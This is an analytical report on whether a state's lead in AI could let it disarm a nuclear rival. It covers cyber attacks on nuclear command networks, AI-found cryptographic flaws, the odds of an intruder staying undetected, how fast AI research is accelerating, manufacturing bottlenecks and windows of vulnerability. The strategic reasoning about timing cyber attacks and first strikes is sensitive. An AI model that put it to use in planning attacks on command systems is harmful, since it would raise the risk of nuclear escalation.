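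*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that isolating nuclear command systems from the internet helps protect them but isn't enough. The United States and Israel used a program called Stuxnet to attack Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, which was isolated from the internet. Stuxnet damaged equipment and slowed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't stop it. Unlike Stuxnet, a cyber attack supporting a first strike would have to work at an exact minute.

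### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

AI's progress in mathematics has also raised concern about encryption. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company had found mathematical flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. The flaws don't affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

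*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial users can do.

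Cryptography keeps military messages secret and helps prove that they are genuine. The NSA's advice concerns public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate securely without having shared a secret beforehand. A launch order can instead rely on codes that commanders and crews received in advance, and a weakness in public-key cryptography wouldn't reveal those. An attacker that could read a rival's military traffic might learn where the mobile launchers were, which would help a disarming first strike, but the order to retaliate could still get through because reading messages doesn't block them.

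But weak cryptography can take years to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and set priorities for equipment they can't patch. The federal deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant encryption is 2030, five years earlier than the previous one. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. A leading state that found a weakness in its rival's military cryptography and kept it secret might be able to use it throughout a lead of 11 to 19 months. VandeHei dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer, so Washington knew of the problem for months before it warned the public.

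The new standards may also be vulnerable. Earlier the same week, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on two of them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. Anthropic says its results are unrelated to the weaknesses in the older cryptography.

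### Getting in and staying unnoticed

To stop an order at a chosen moment, a state would probably have to enter its rival's command network well in advance and stay there. Winter-Levy expects such networks to be among a country's best protected. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that an attacker's program usually has to operate inside the defender's network, where communicating too much with the attacker could reveal it. An AI agent that made its own decisions would need less communication, but it would be limited to the memory and computing power available there, while the defender could run larger models on better hardware.

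The risk of discovery grows with time. Suppose the attacker needs access to four separate networks, and the rival has a 5 percent chance each month of finding the intruder in each one. Over 11 months, the attacker's chance of staying unnoticed in all four is

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10.

If AI shortened the preparation so that the attacker needed access for only one month, the chance of staying undetected would be 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The 5 percent weekly chance of detection is only an illustration, but it suggests that AI might help an attacker more by shortening the operation than by making the intruder harder to detect.

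A rival that found an intruder in peacetime might remove it and repair the flaw, but in a crisis the same discovery could look like the start of a first strike. The rival might not be able to tell spying from preparation for sabotage, since both begin with access. Schneider argues that complex networks, and connections between nuclear and conventional systems, increase the risk of unintended escalation. An attacker that meant to disrupt only a rival's conventional forces could cut off some of its nuclear forces by mistake.

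There is little evidence of how leaders would behave. *Out of the Loop Again* describes a 2023 war-game study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in which many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so the percentages are a poor guide to real governments, but they give some reason to think a leading state might use such a weapon. How the victim would react is just as uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation, and notes that India carried out such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan didn't respond with nuclear weapons, but it wasn't facing the loss of its whole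 deterrent.

The attacker would also have to rely on a weapon it had never tried on the real target. Winter-Levy explains that a test on the rival's network could look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a virtual or physical copy. AI could rehearse the attack thousands of times, but if the copy left out one backup radio, every rehearsal would leave it out too. Even during the attack, it would be hard to tell whether the attack had worked. If the rival had launched no missiles, its commanders might be cut off, or they might still be deciding what to do.

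### How AI helps the defender

A network's owner can also use AI to look for flaws, and has the advantage of possessing the code. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the best models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, though it currently gives nuclear uses of AI a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

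Epoch AI concludes that if everyone had access to a model like Mythos, software owners would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Faster repairs are difficult for a nuclear command system because its operators have to test every change. A faulty repair could block a valid order or let through a false one. AI can write and test repairs quickly, but officers still have to trust the repairs enough to install them, and some equipment can't be updated.

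A state can also protect a program with a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the program never does certain things. Experts used to need years to write such proofs even for fairly small programs, but AI is making this much faster. The method is particularly valuable to a state that is behind in AI, because a correct proof holds however capable the attacker is. Unlike a patch, which removes one flaw, a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including some that only the leading state's AI could have found. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify, and it assumes that the hardware works as described. It also doesn't protect against disloyal officers or radio jamming.

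The rival could do much of this work with the AI it had before the agreement, or with models that anyone can download. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning about AI and cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands. Wider access to these abilities would also help a threatened state defend itself. The greatest danger to that state would come from flaws that only the newest AI could find, in systems the state couldn't prove safe or quickly replace.

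### Fail-safe reviews

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams urges every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that a state can adequately test its technology.

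Williams thinks keeping a person in charge of the launch decision isn't enough, because AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that shapes what that person believes. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. An attacker that corrupted such a system might not need to block an order to retaliate, because it could persuade leaders that no attack was under way.

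Fail-safe reviews are mainly meant to prevent unauthorized launches, whereas a leading state would be trying to block an authorized one. Safeguards against the first can make the second easier, since each extra check on an order gives an attacker something else to disrupt. But a thorough review could help with both problems by identifying every component a launch depends on. It might find that several supposedly separate radio systems share the same software. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that American nuclear command needs better governance and more resilience as well as technical upgrades.

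### Retaliation without a live order

Cutting off a country's leaders from their nuclear forces might not be enough to prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. Lalwani explained on 80,000 Hours that the submarine's commander follows set procedures to judge whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and opens the letter if it has. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. An attacker can't know whether it does, so it couldn't assume that cutting communications would protect it from the submarine's 40 or so warheads.

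The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Russia is widely believed to have kept. Winter-Levy describes it as a way to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. Accounts differ on whether officers on duty would have to approve the launch. An attacker could try to disable Perimeter along with the rest of Russia's command system, but a mistake might set it off.

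Both arrangements are meant for use after a government has been destroyed, so a loss of contact alone might not activate them. If a cyber attack cut off contact with London but there had been no nuclear explosions, a British commander would have good reason to wait. The leading state could gain some time this way, but only until its first nuclear weapons landed.

China has announced nothing comparable. It keeps most of its warheads in storage in peacetime, so it would have to send orders to move them and fit them to missiles before it could order most of its force to launch. A loss of communications might therefore hinder China's retaliation more than Britain's. A government that feared being cut off from its forces could give commanders authority to launch in advance or automate more of the launch process, but either would create new dangers.

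### Delaying retaliation and preventing it

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to keep orders from reaching the rival's crews until it had destroyed their weapons or the rival had surrendered. Meanwhile, the rival would be repairing equipment, switching to spare radios and sending messengers. Delaying retaliation would be much easier, and Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack might be useful mainly for giving the rest of a first strike more time. How much the delay would help depends on which weapons the attacker is trying to destroy.

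A delay of a few minutes could be enough to stop missiles in silos from being launched. If China's leaders and crews needed 15 of the 26 or so minutes that a satellite alert would give them, a delay of just over 11 minutes would leave about 100 loaded missiles in their silos when the warheads landed. Pimpale also expects a cyber attack to help an attacker destroy a rival's silos by lengthening the time the rival needs to retaliate. Even if China had its network working again an hour later, the missiles would be gone. The cyber attack would have to begin at the right moment, though, because leaders who suddenly lost contact with their satellites might take that as a warning.

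Mobile launchers in their garrisons are exposed in the same way, and a delayed order to disperse would keep them there. Once they are on the road, extra time helps the attacker only if it can find them faster than they move. An attacker with missile defences might also benefit if the rival's units received their orders at different times and fired their missiles a few at a time instead of all at once. The rival could reduce this problem by including a common launch time in the order.

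Delaying the order to retaliate would achieve very little against submarines. A crew that received the order a week late could still destroy the same cities. In Stefanick's example of a 180-day search by ten attack submarines, a week's delay would give the searchers about an 11 percent chance of finding each of the five target submarines and roughly one chance in 60,000 of finding them all.

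## How quickly could a leading state turn AI progress into fielded weapons and sensors?

A leading state has to manufacture satellites, undersea drones and interceptors before it can use them, unlike hacking software. Most routes to a decisive advantage therefore depend on how long a state takes to turn better AI into equipment its forces can use, and on how much AI can shorten that time.

### From a better AI to a system in service

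Suppose the leading state wants a constellation of radar satellites to follow a rival's mobile launchers. It first trains better AI and puts it to work on the project. Even this takes organising, because most computing power belongs to companies that use it for other things. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments track "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between deciding to use computing power for a national purpose and having it available.

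Some systems would also need more invention than others. Radar that detects moving trucks already exists, so the satellites would need little new science, whereas a new way of detecting submarines might need a lot. AI can search the literature, propose ideas and run simulations, but it can't reliably simulate an effect that nobody has measured. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run its experiments and report the results.

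AI could save the most time in design. Pimpale expects it to write most of the software, then lay out circuit boards and wiring, and later produce drawings that a machinist or a 3D printer can work from. He says the models of early 2026 were poor at physical reasoning, but he attributes this to a shortage of training data, which AI companies could pay to fix.

Testing is harder to speed up. Simulations can weed out bad designs, and a rich state can test many copies at once. But a test of whether a part lasts two years in orbit takes two years, unless engineers trust a shorter test under harsher conditions. Background noise in the sea can change greatly between winter and summer, so a navy that wants to know whether a sensor works all year has to wait about six months to test it in the other season.

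AI can plan production and catch mistakes, but factories still need machine tools, materials, electricity, and workers or robots. Someone then has to launch any new satellites, and operators have to learn what the satellites can and can't do. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

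Last, a leader has to decide to rely on the system. Proving that a tracking network almost never loses a submarine could take most of an 11-month lead, and better AI wouldn't make the rival's submarines patrol more often to provide more chances to test it. AI could help the leader's advisers understand the results, but it couldn't supply a missing performance record.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

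The evidence is best for the first step, AI progress itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

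That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

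If AI progress were twice as fast as before, an 11-month lead would equal 22 months of progress at the old rate. It would equal about 12 months at 1.1 times the old rate and about 32 months at 2.9 times. If progress kept accelerating, the lead could exceed all of these figures. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

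Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

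Both of Google's statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Things may also have changed between October and November, or Anthropic may be getting more out of its AI than Google is. A leading state that nationalised or coordinated its laboratories might spread the best methods among them, but nobody has measured how much that would help.

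Other evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests several curves against four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A state couldn't count on another new kind of model to bring a similar improvement during its lead.

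Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continuing exponential gains on some tasks but weaker performance on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, and much harder when the task is to choose a research direction. A weapons programme needs both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a simulated antenna meets its specification, but choosing which of five doubtful ways of detecting submarines to fund takes judgement.

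### How much faster the researchers have to work

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall pace:

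(1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2.

Cotra uses a range of two to three times. But researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. If labour and experiments are equally important, the speed of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiments).

With the same number of experiments, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, but considers this figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models, though self-reports are a weak check on Cotra's estimate.

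The same formula can be applied to weapons research, though its assumption that researchers' work and experiments are equally important is only a guess there. If AI made a sensor laboratory's researchers ten times as productive but the laboratory could run no more experiments than before, it would make discoveries about 3.2 times as fast. To make them ten times as fast with the same number of experiments, its researchers would have to be 100 times as productive.

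AI research is also unusually well suited to rapid progress, because its experiments are programs that run on computers, its measurements arrive as data, and the finished product can be copied in minutes. To test a design, a torpedo laboratory has to build the weapon, take it to sea and recover it. Faster AI research could give that laboratory better software, but it would not change the test ranges and factories.

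### A bottleneck calculation

A weapons programme has some work that AI can do faster and some that it can't. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the original time by a factor of *s*, a programme that used to take *T* years takes

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

If AI made six years of a ten-year programme go ten times faster, those six years would shrink to 0.6. The other four years would remain, so the programme would take 4.6 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, the programme would still take four years. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that Pimpale cites in discussing the limits of AI-assisted research.

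| Share of the ten years that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 80 percent | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 90 percent | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 95 percent | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

To cut a ten-year programme to one year, AI would have to take over work that accounts for at least 90 percent of the original time, even if it did that work instantly. If AI made work only ten times faster, it would have to speed up every part of the programme, including construction and tests. Once AI is fast, making it faster saves very little time, so a state that wanted its weapons sooner would do better to build more test ranges.

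The same reasoning appears in an online discussion of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's productivity. If developers spent half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be sped up or replaced, even instantaneous coding could at most double their output. One participant says that AI lets a team try more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

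However, the calculation assumes that a programme keeps its old structure. A determined government could build factories before it had finished testing, and accept that some of the money would be wasted. The United States did this in the Second World War, when it built huge plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium before anyone knew that the bombs would work. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the army took charge of the project. AI might also find a design that used parts already in production, or choose tests so well that engineers needed fewer. If changes like these halved the remaining four years in the first example, the programme would take 2.6 years.

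AI could also create new bottlenecks. If it produced ten times as many promising designs, they would have to wait for the same test ranges. Projects pursued at once might compete for the same launch sites, specialist alloys and engineers with security clearances. This competition could be severe because the leading state would need satellites, interceptors and undersea sensors at the same time.

### Pimpale's forecast of cheaper weapons

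Pimpale starts with cost rather than time. He expects a 90 percent saving on military hardware by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics, because he thinks most of the hardware's cost comes from office work. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and most of it pays for engineers and analysis. Another 21 to 22 percent goes to finance, legal work, compliance and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is recorded as cost of revenues, which combines the work of technicians and engineers with purchased parts. Pimpale also cites a study by the computer scientist Edward Felten and his co-authors that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate.

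These figures support a large saving, but a tenfold one would also require cutting the cost of revenues. If AI eliminated all spending in the first two categories, total spending would fall to between 31 and 51 percent of its old level, a two- to threefold reduction. To reach 10 percent, the company with the lower cost of revenues would also have to cut that cost by about two-thirds, and the other company by about four-fifths. AI wouldn't eliminate all research spending either, since that budget also pays for propellant, hardware and test sites.

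Pimpale expects the savings to spread through the supply chain. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and for tests that qualify it for use in space. If AI made this work cheaper at every supplier, purchased parts would cost less too. He expects even larger savings in defence, where companies have to document everything and can hire only people with security clearances.

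A state that wanted thousands of interceptors would gain less from this effect than a company that builds a few rockets, because a long production run already spreads the cost of research over many units. Mass production and AI would save some of the same money, so adding their separate savings together would overstate the total. An industry's exposure to AI measures how much its tasks overlap with what AI can do, not how far its costs will fall.

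Pimpale bases his date on AI continuing to improve at about the pace of the past few years. If METR's estimate is right and the acceleration lasts, AI could reach the abilities he describes well before the mid-2030s. But reaching them sooner wouldn't shorten the two to five years that he estimates a state would need, after gaining a sufficient AI lead, to build the forces for a disarming first strike. Even two years is longer than the 11 to 19 months that the United States might gain by leaving an agreement, and finishing in two years would require several huge projects to run at the same time without a serious delay.

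### A century of undersea research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research progress ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. Before the last one deployed, sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level planners had expected by the time that submarine retired.

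They offer this as an illustration and don't predict when AI will reach any particular ability. It is useful mainly for showing how poorly a long-lived weapon suits a period of rapid scientific progress. It doesn't cover how research would become ten times faster, which by the formula above could take researchers who were 100 times as productive, or many more experiments at sea. It also doesn't cover how soon anyone would build the sensors.

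Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, can make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they have to be kept very cold. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is starting to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although researchers have confirmed no breakthrough. Such a material could make the sensors practical at sea. But magnetic signals fade so quickly with distance that even a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive would raise the range only from one kilometre to ten. That would greatly help a drone guarding a strait, but the attacker would still need tens of thousands of sensors to cover an ocean.

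Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science in general. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers would then keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but as of February 2026 they had found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, which strengthens the optimists' case more for theory than for work that depends on sea trials.

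### Factories that build factories

If building things takes the longest, a leading state could try to automate that too. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how robots could build factories that make more robots. They estimate that AI could increase physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers better. Robot factories using today's physical technology might then double in number about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

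A factory system that doubles every year is extraordinarily fast by the standards of any modern economy, but it may still be too slow for a short lead. Pimpale thinks a missile defence might need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If a state begins by making *r* interceptors a year, and its output doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years it has made

*N* = (*rD* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1).

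Suppose the state starts by making 1,000 a year. If output doubles every year, it will take just over six years to make a total of 100,000. If output doubles every six months, it will take about three and a half. To finish in 17 months, the state would have to double output every two months. If better-directed human workers had already raised output to 10,000 a year, yearly doubling would reach the same total in three years, but the state would have used part of its lead getting there.

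These times exclude the time needed to design the first robot factory and get it running. They also assume that mines, refineries and power stations grow at the same pace, since a factory can't double its output without more metal. But a government that cared only about interceptors could divert materials and workers from the rest of the economy, as governments have done in major wars, and grow that one industry much faster than the economy as a whole.

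An industrial explosion is therefore the most serious reason to think a lead of several years could be decisive. It gives much less support to the claim that a few months would be enough, unless the leading state already had the robot factories when it left the agreement, or had AI that could design machines far beyond what engineers now know how to build.

### Inventions nobody has thought of

That last possibility is the hardest to assess, because a list of the limits of sonar, radar and lasers covers only known types of sensors. Pruet and colleagues point out that many of the most disruptive discoveries came as surprises, including quantum algorithms for breaking encryption, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI itself. They consider it an open question whether AI can make such discoveries. They also note that technologies with no obvious military purpose have changed the balance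 of power. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude, also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

This argument shows that nobody can rule out a sudden threat to nuclear forces just because the known methods fail. It also gives a threatened government a reason not to rely on a single kind of hiding place. The argument is stronger when one state has much better AI than it is in ordinary scientific competition, because a laboratory that makes more discoveries will probably make more surprising ones.

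It can't give a probability or a date, however, or show that the surprise would favour the attacker, since an unexpected material might make submarines quieter. The leading state would probably find that material first, but might be unable to stop its rival from learning about it. Most importantly, a discovery doesn't remove the later steps. The mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm for breaking encryption in 1994, and more than 30 years later no publicly known quantum computer is big enough to use it on real messages. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first bomb test came six and a half years later, even with a wartime emergency programme for the second half of that time.

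The exceptions are inventions that consist only of information, such as a new way to break a code or to recognise a launcher in old satellite images, because they need no factory. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it. AI might make such discoveries inside a data centre, where a rival would have almost no chance of noticing them. Within a short lead, an unforeseen piece of mathematics or software is therefore a more plausible danger to nuclear forces than an unforeseen machine.

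### Hidden software and visible hardware

The routes to a disarming capability differ a good deal in how long they would take and how visible they would be to a rival. The table gives roughly how long each would take, starting from the day the leading state has the AI it needs. The estimates come from different authors, who made different assumptions.

| Route | Likely time | Evidence for the time | What a rival could see |
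|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing existing images and signals | Weeks to months | The length of tasks AI could do doubled every four months in METR's original data (Newsroom America) | Almost nothing |
| Cyber operations | Months, or longer without existing access | The UK AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking time horizon doubled every 4.7 months (The Decoder) | Nothing, unless it finds an intruder |
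| Radar satellites | 2 to 5 years | First American satellite due in 2028; 2 to 5 years for a full first-strike capability (Pimpale) | Launches and orbits |
| Interceptors in orbit | 2 to 10 years | Pimpale's estimate at the low end; American plans for newer defences by 2035 at the high end (Arms Control Association) | Flight tests, launches and orbits |
| Seabed sensors and undersea drones | 5 years or more | China announced a five-year plan for a network in two nearby seas (Stefanick) | Factories and cable-laying ships, but few of the drones themselves |
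| A sensor based on new science | Unknown | A scenario of a century's research between 2030 and 2040 (Pruet and colleagues) | Little before construction begins |

The software timelines are the least certain because they reflect how fast models improve, not how fast a military can use them. An intelligence agency might have to connect a new model to classified archives, check its answers and persuade analysts to trust it, which could take longer than training the model. But the agency wouldn't need a factory, and it could start with the tasks the model handled most reliably.

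AI may also improve unevenly in ways that favour the hidden routes. Pruet and colleagues describe a possibility between gradual improvement and a sudden decisive advantage. They call it "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. The leading state could then be far ahead in breaking into networks while its engineers were still waiting for parts for new weapons and sensors.

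This creates a practical problem for the attacker, because the fast routes and the slow ones have to be ready on the same day. Take the earlier illustration of four secret intrusions, each with a 5 percent chance of discovery every month. If the state broke in early and then waited three years for its interceptors, its chance of staying hidden in all four networks would be

0.95¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,600. It could break in later instead, but its rival might have repaired the flaws by then or replaced the equipment. Knowledge of where launchers hide would go out of date too, as crews changed their habits.

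A state could avoid much of this delay by building the hardware before it left the agreement. A treaty that limits AI wouldn't necessarily limit satellites or interceptors, and the United States already plans both for other reasons. It could spend years putting them into orbit while it complied, then leave and use its AI lead only to improve their software. In the bottleneck calculation, this would be like starting a ten-year programme with most of the slow work already done.

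Pimpale also suggests that a state might hide what a satellite constellation is for, and mentions the possibility of turning Starlink, SpaceX's communications satellites, into a radar system. New software can't give a satellite a bigger antenna or more electrical power, but it could make a satellite that already carries a suitable radar much more useful without changing anything a rival could photograph.

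## Could threatened states protect their forces in time, and what dangers would that create?

A threatened state doesn't need AI as good as the leading state's to protect its missiles, but it does have to notice the danger and respond before the leading state can disarm it. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes first, there is a window of vulnerability when one side can disarm the other because countermeasures are not yet in place.

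### How long a window would last

Suppose the leading state's new capability works *F* months after its exit. Its rival notices the threat after *N* months and then needs *R* months to complete its response. The window lasts

*W* = *N* + *R* − *F* months,

and if the result is zero or less, no window opens. The table applies this to two threats to mobile launchers, a fleet of radar satellites and a hidden breakthrough in analysing existing images. The numbers are only illustrative.

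| Case | Capability works (*F*) | Rival notices (*N*) | Response takes (*R*) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, prompt response | 48 | 12 | 12 | None, with 24 months to spare |
| Satellites, slow response | 48 | 12 | 42 | 6 months |
| Hidden breakthrough, rival waits for evidence | 6 | 17 | 4 | 15 months |
| Hidden breakthrough, rival reacts to the exit | 6 | 1 | 4 | None, with 1 month to spare |

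A rival can watch satellites going into orbit, which should give it time to protect its forces, but less than the fleet's completion date suggests, because satellites become useful before the last one is launched. If half the fleet could track launchers from month 30, a rival that responded promptly would finish with six months to spare instead of 24. A government that argued about money for two and a half years before starting a year's work would leave its forces exposed for six months, even if the satellites were useless until the fleet was complete.

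The hidden case assumes that the United States has an 11-month lead. In month 6, its AI learns to find Chinese launchers in images the United States already has. China's AI reaches the same level in month 17. If China then tests it on pictures of its own launchers, it discovers that they can be found, and its nets and decoys are ready in month 21. The launchers are exposed for 15 months, which is the 11-month lead plus the four months China takes to respond. With a 19-month lead, they would be exposed for 23 months. Responding faster helps only a little, since cutting the response to two months would still leave them exposed for 13. China would do much better to treat the exit from the agreement as its warning.

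A rival may also take far longer to notice, as the Soviet Union did when American submarines trailed its own during the Cold War. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, which found that the Soviet Union was slow to change both its submarines and how it used them.

However, the leading state couldn't use the whole 15-month window. If its leaders needed ten months of testing before they trusted the new system, only five would remain. Winter-Levy expects military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the state down too. To disarm China, it would also need China's submarines and silos to be vulnerable during the same months as its launchers.

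### Responses that take weeks or months

Within hours or days, a government can put more crews on duty, drive its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and load its bombers. Within weeks, it can send out every submarine that isn't under repair. It can also prepare for launch on warning if it already has the satellites, radars and silos.

China would gain a lot from these steps because it normally has only about one missile submarine at sea. If an attacker had an independent 0.9 chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying all those at sea would fall from 0.9 with one submarine to 0.66 with four. But submarines that left together would run out of food at the same time. If each could spend three months at sea and then needed three in port, China could keep only two of the four at sea continuously.

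A state with some months to prepare can put up nets, build decoys, lay landlines and install spare radios. It can also load more warheads onto its existing missiles, which would make any missiles that survived an attack harder for missile defences to stop.

| Time needed | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to weeks | Higher alert, dispersal, more submarines at sea, launch on warning | More accidents and false alarms, and hard to keep up |
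| Months | Nets, decoys, more warheads on existing missiles, tougher communications | Better AI may see through decoys, and added warheads alarm rivals |
| Years | New submarines, silos and missiles | Too late for a short lead |

### Why new submarines would come too late

The US Columbia class of submarines shows how slow the last group is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the US Navy has called the class its top priority since 2013 and bought the first boat in fiscal year 2021. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that in 2024 the Navy expected to receive the boat 12 to 16 months late. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy to receive first Columbia-class nuclear submarine in 2028* gives fiscal year 2030 as the target for its first patrol. Even if the Navy meets that target, the boat will take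 about nine years to go from purchase to patrol. The 12 new submarines will replace 14 old ones, so the program will maintain the fleet without enlarging it.

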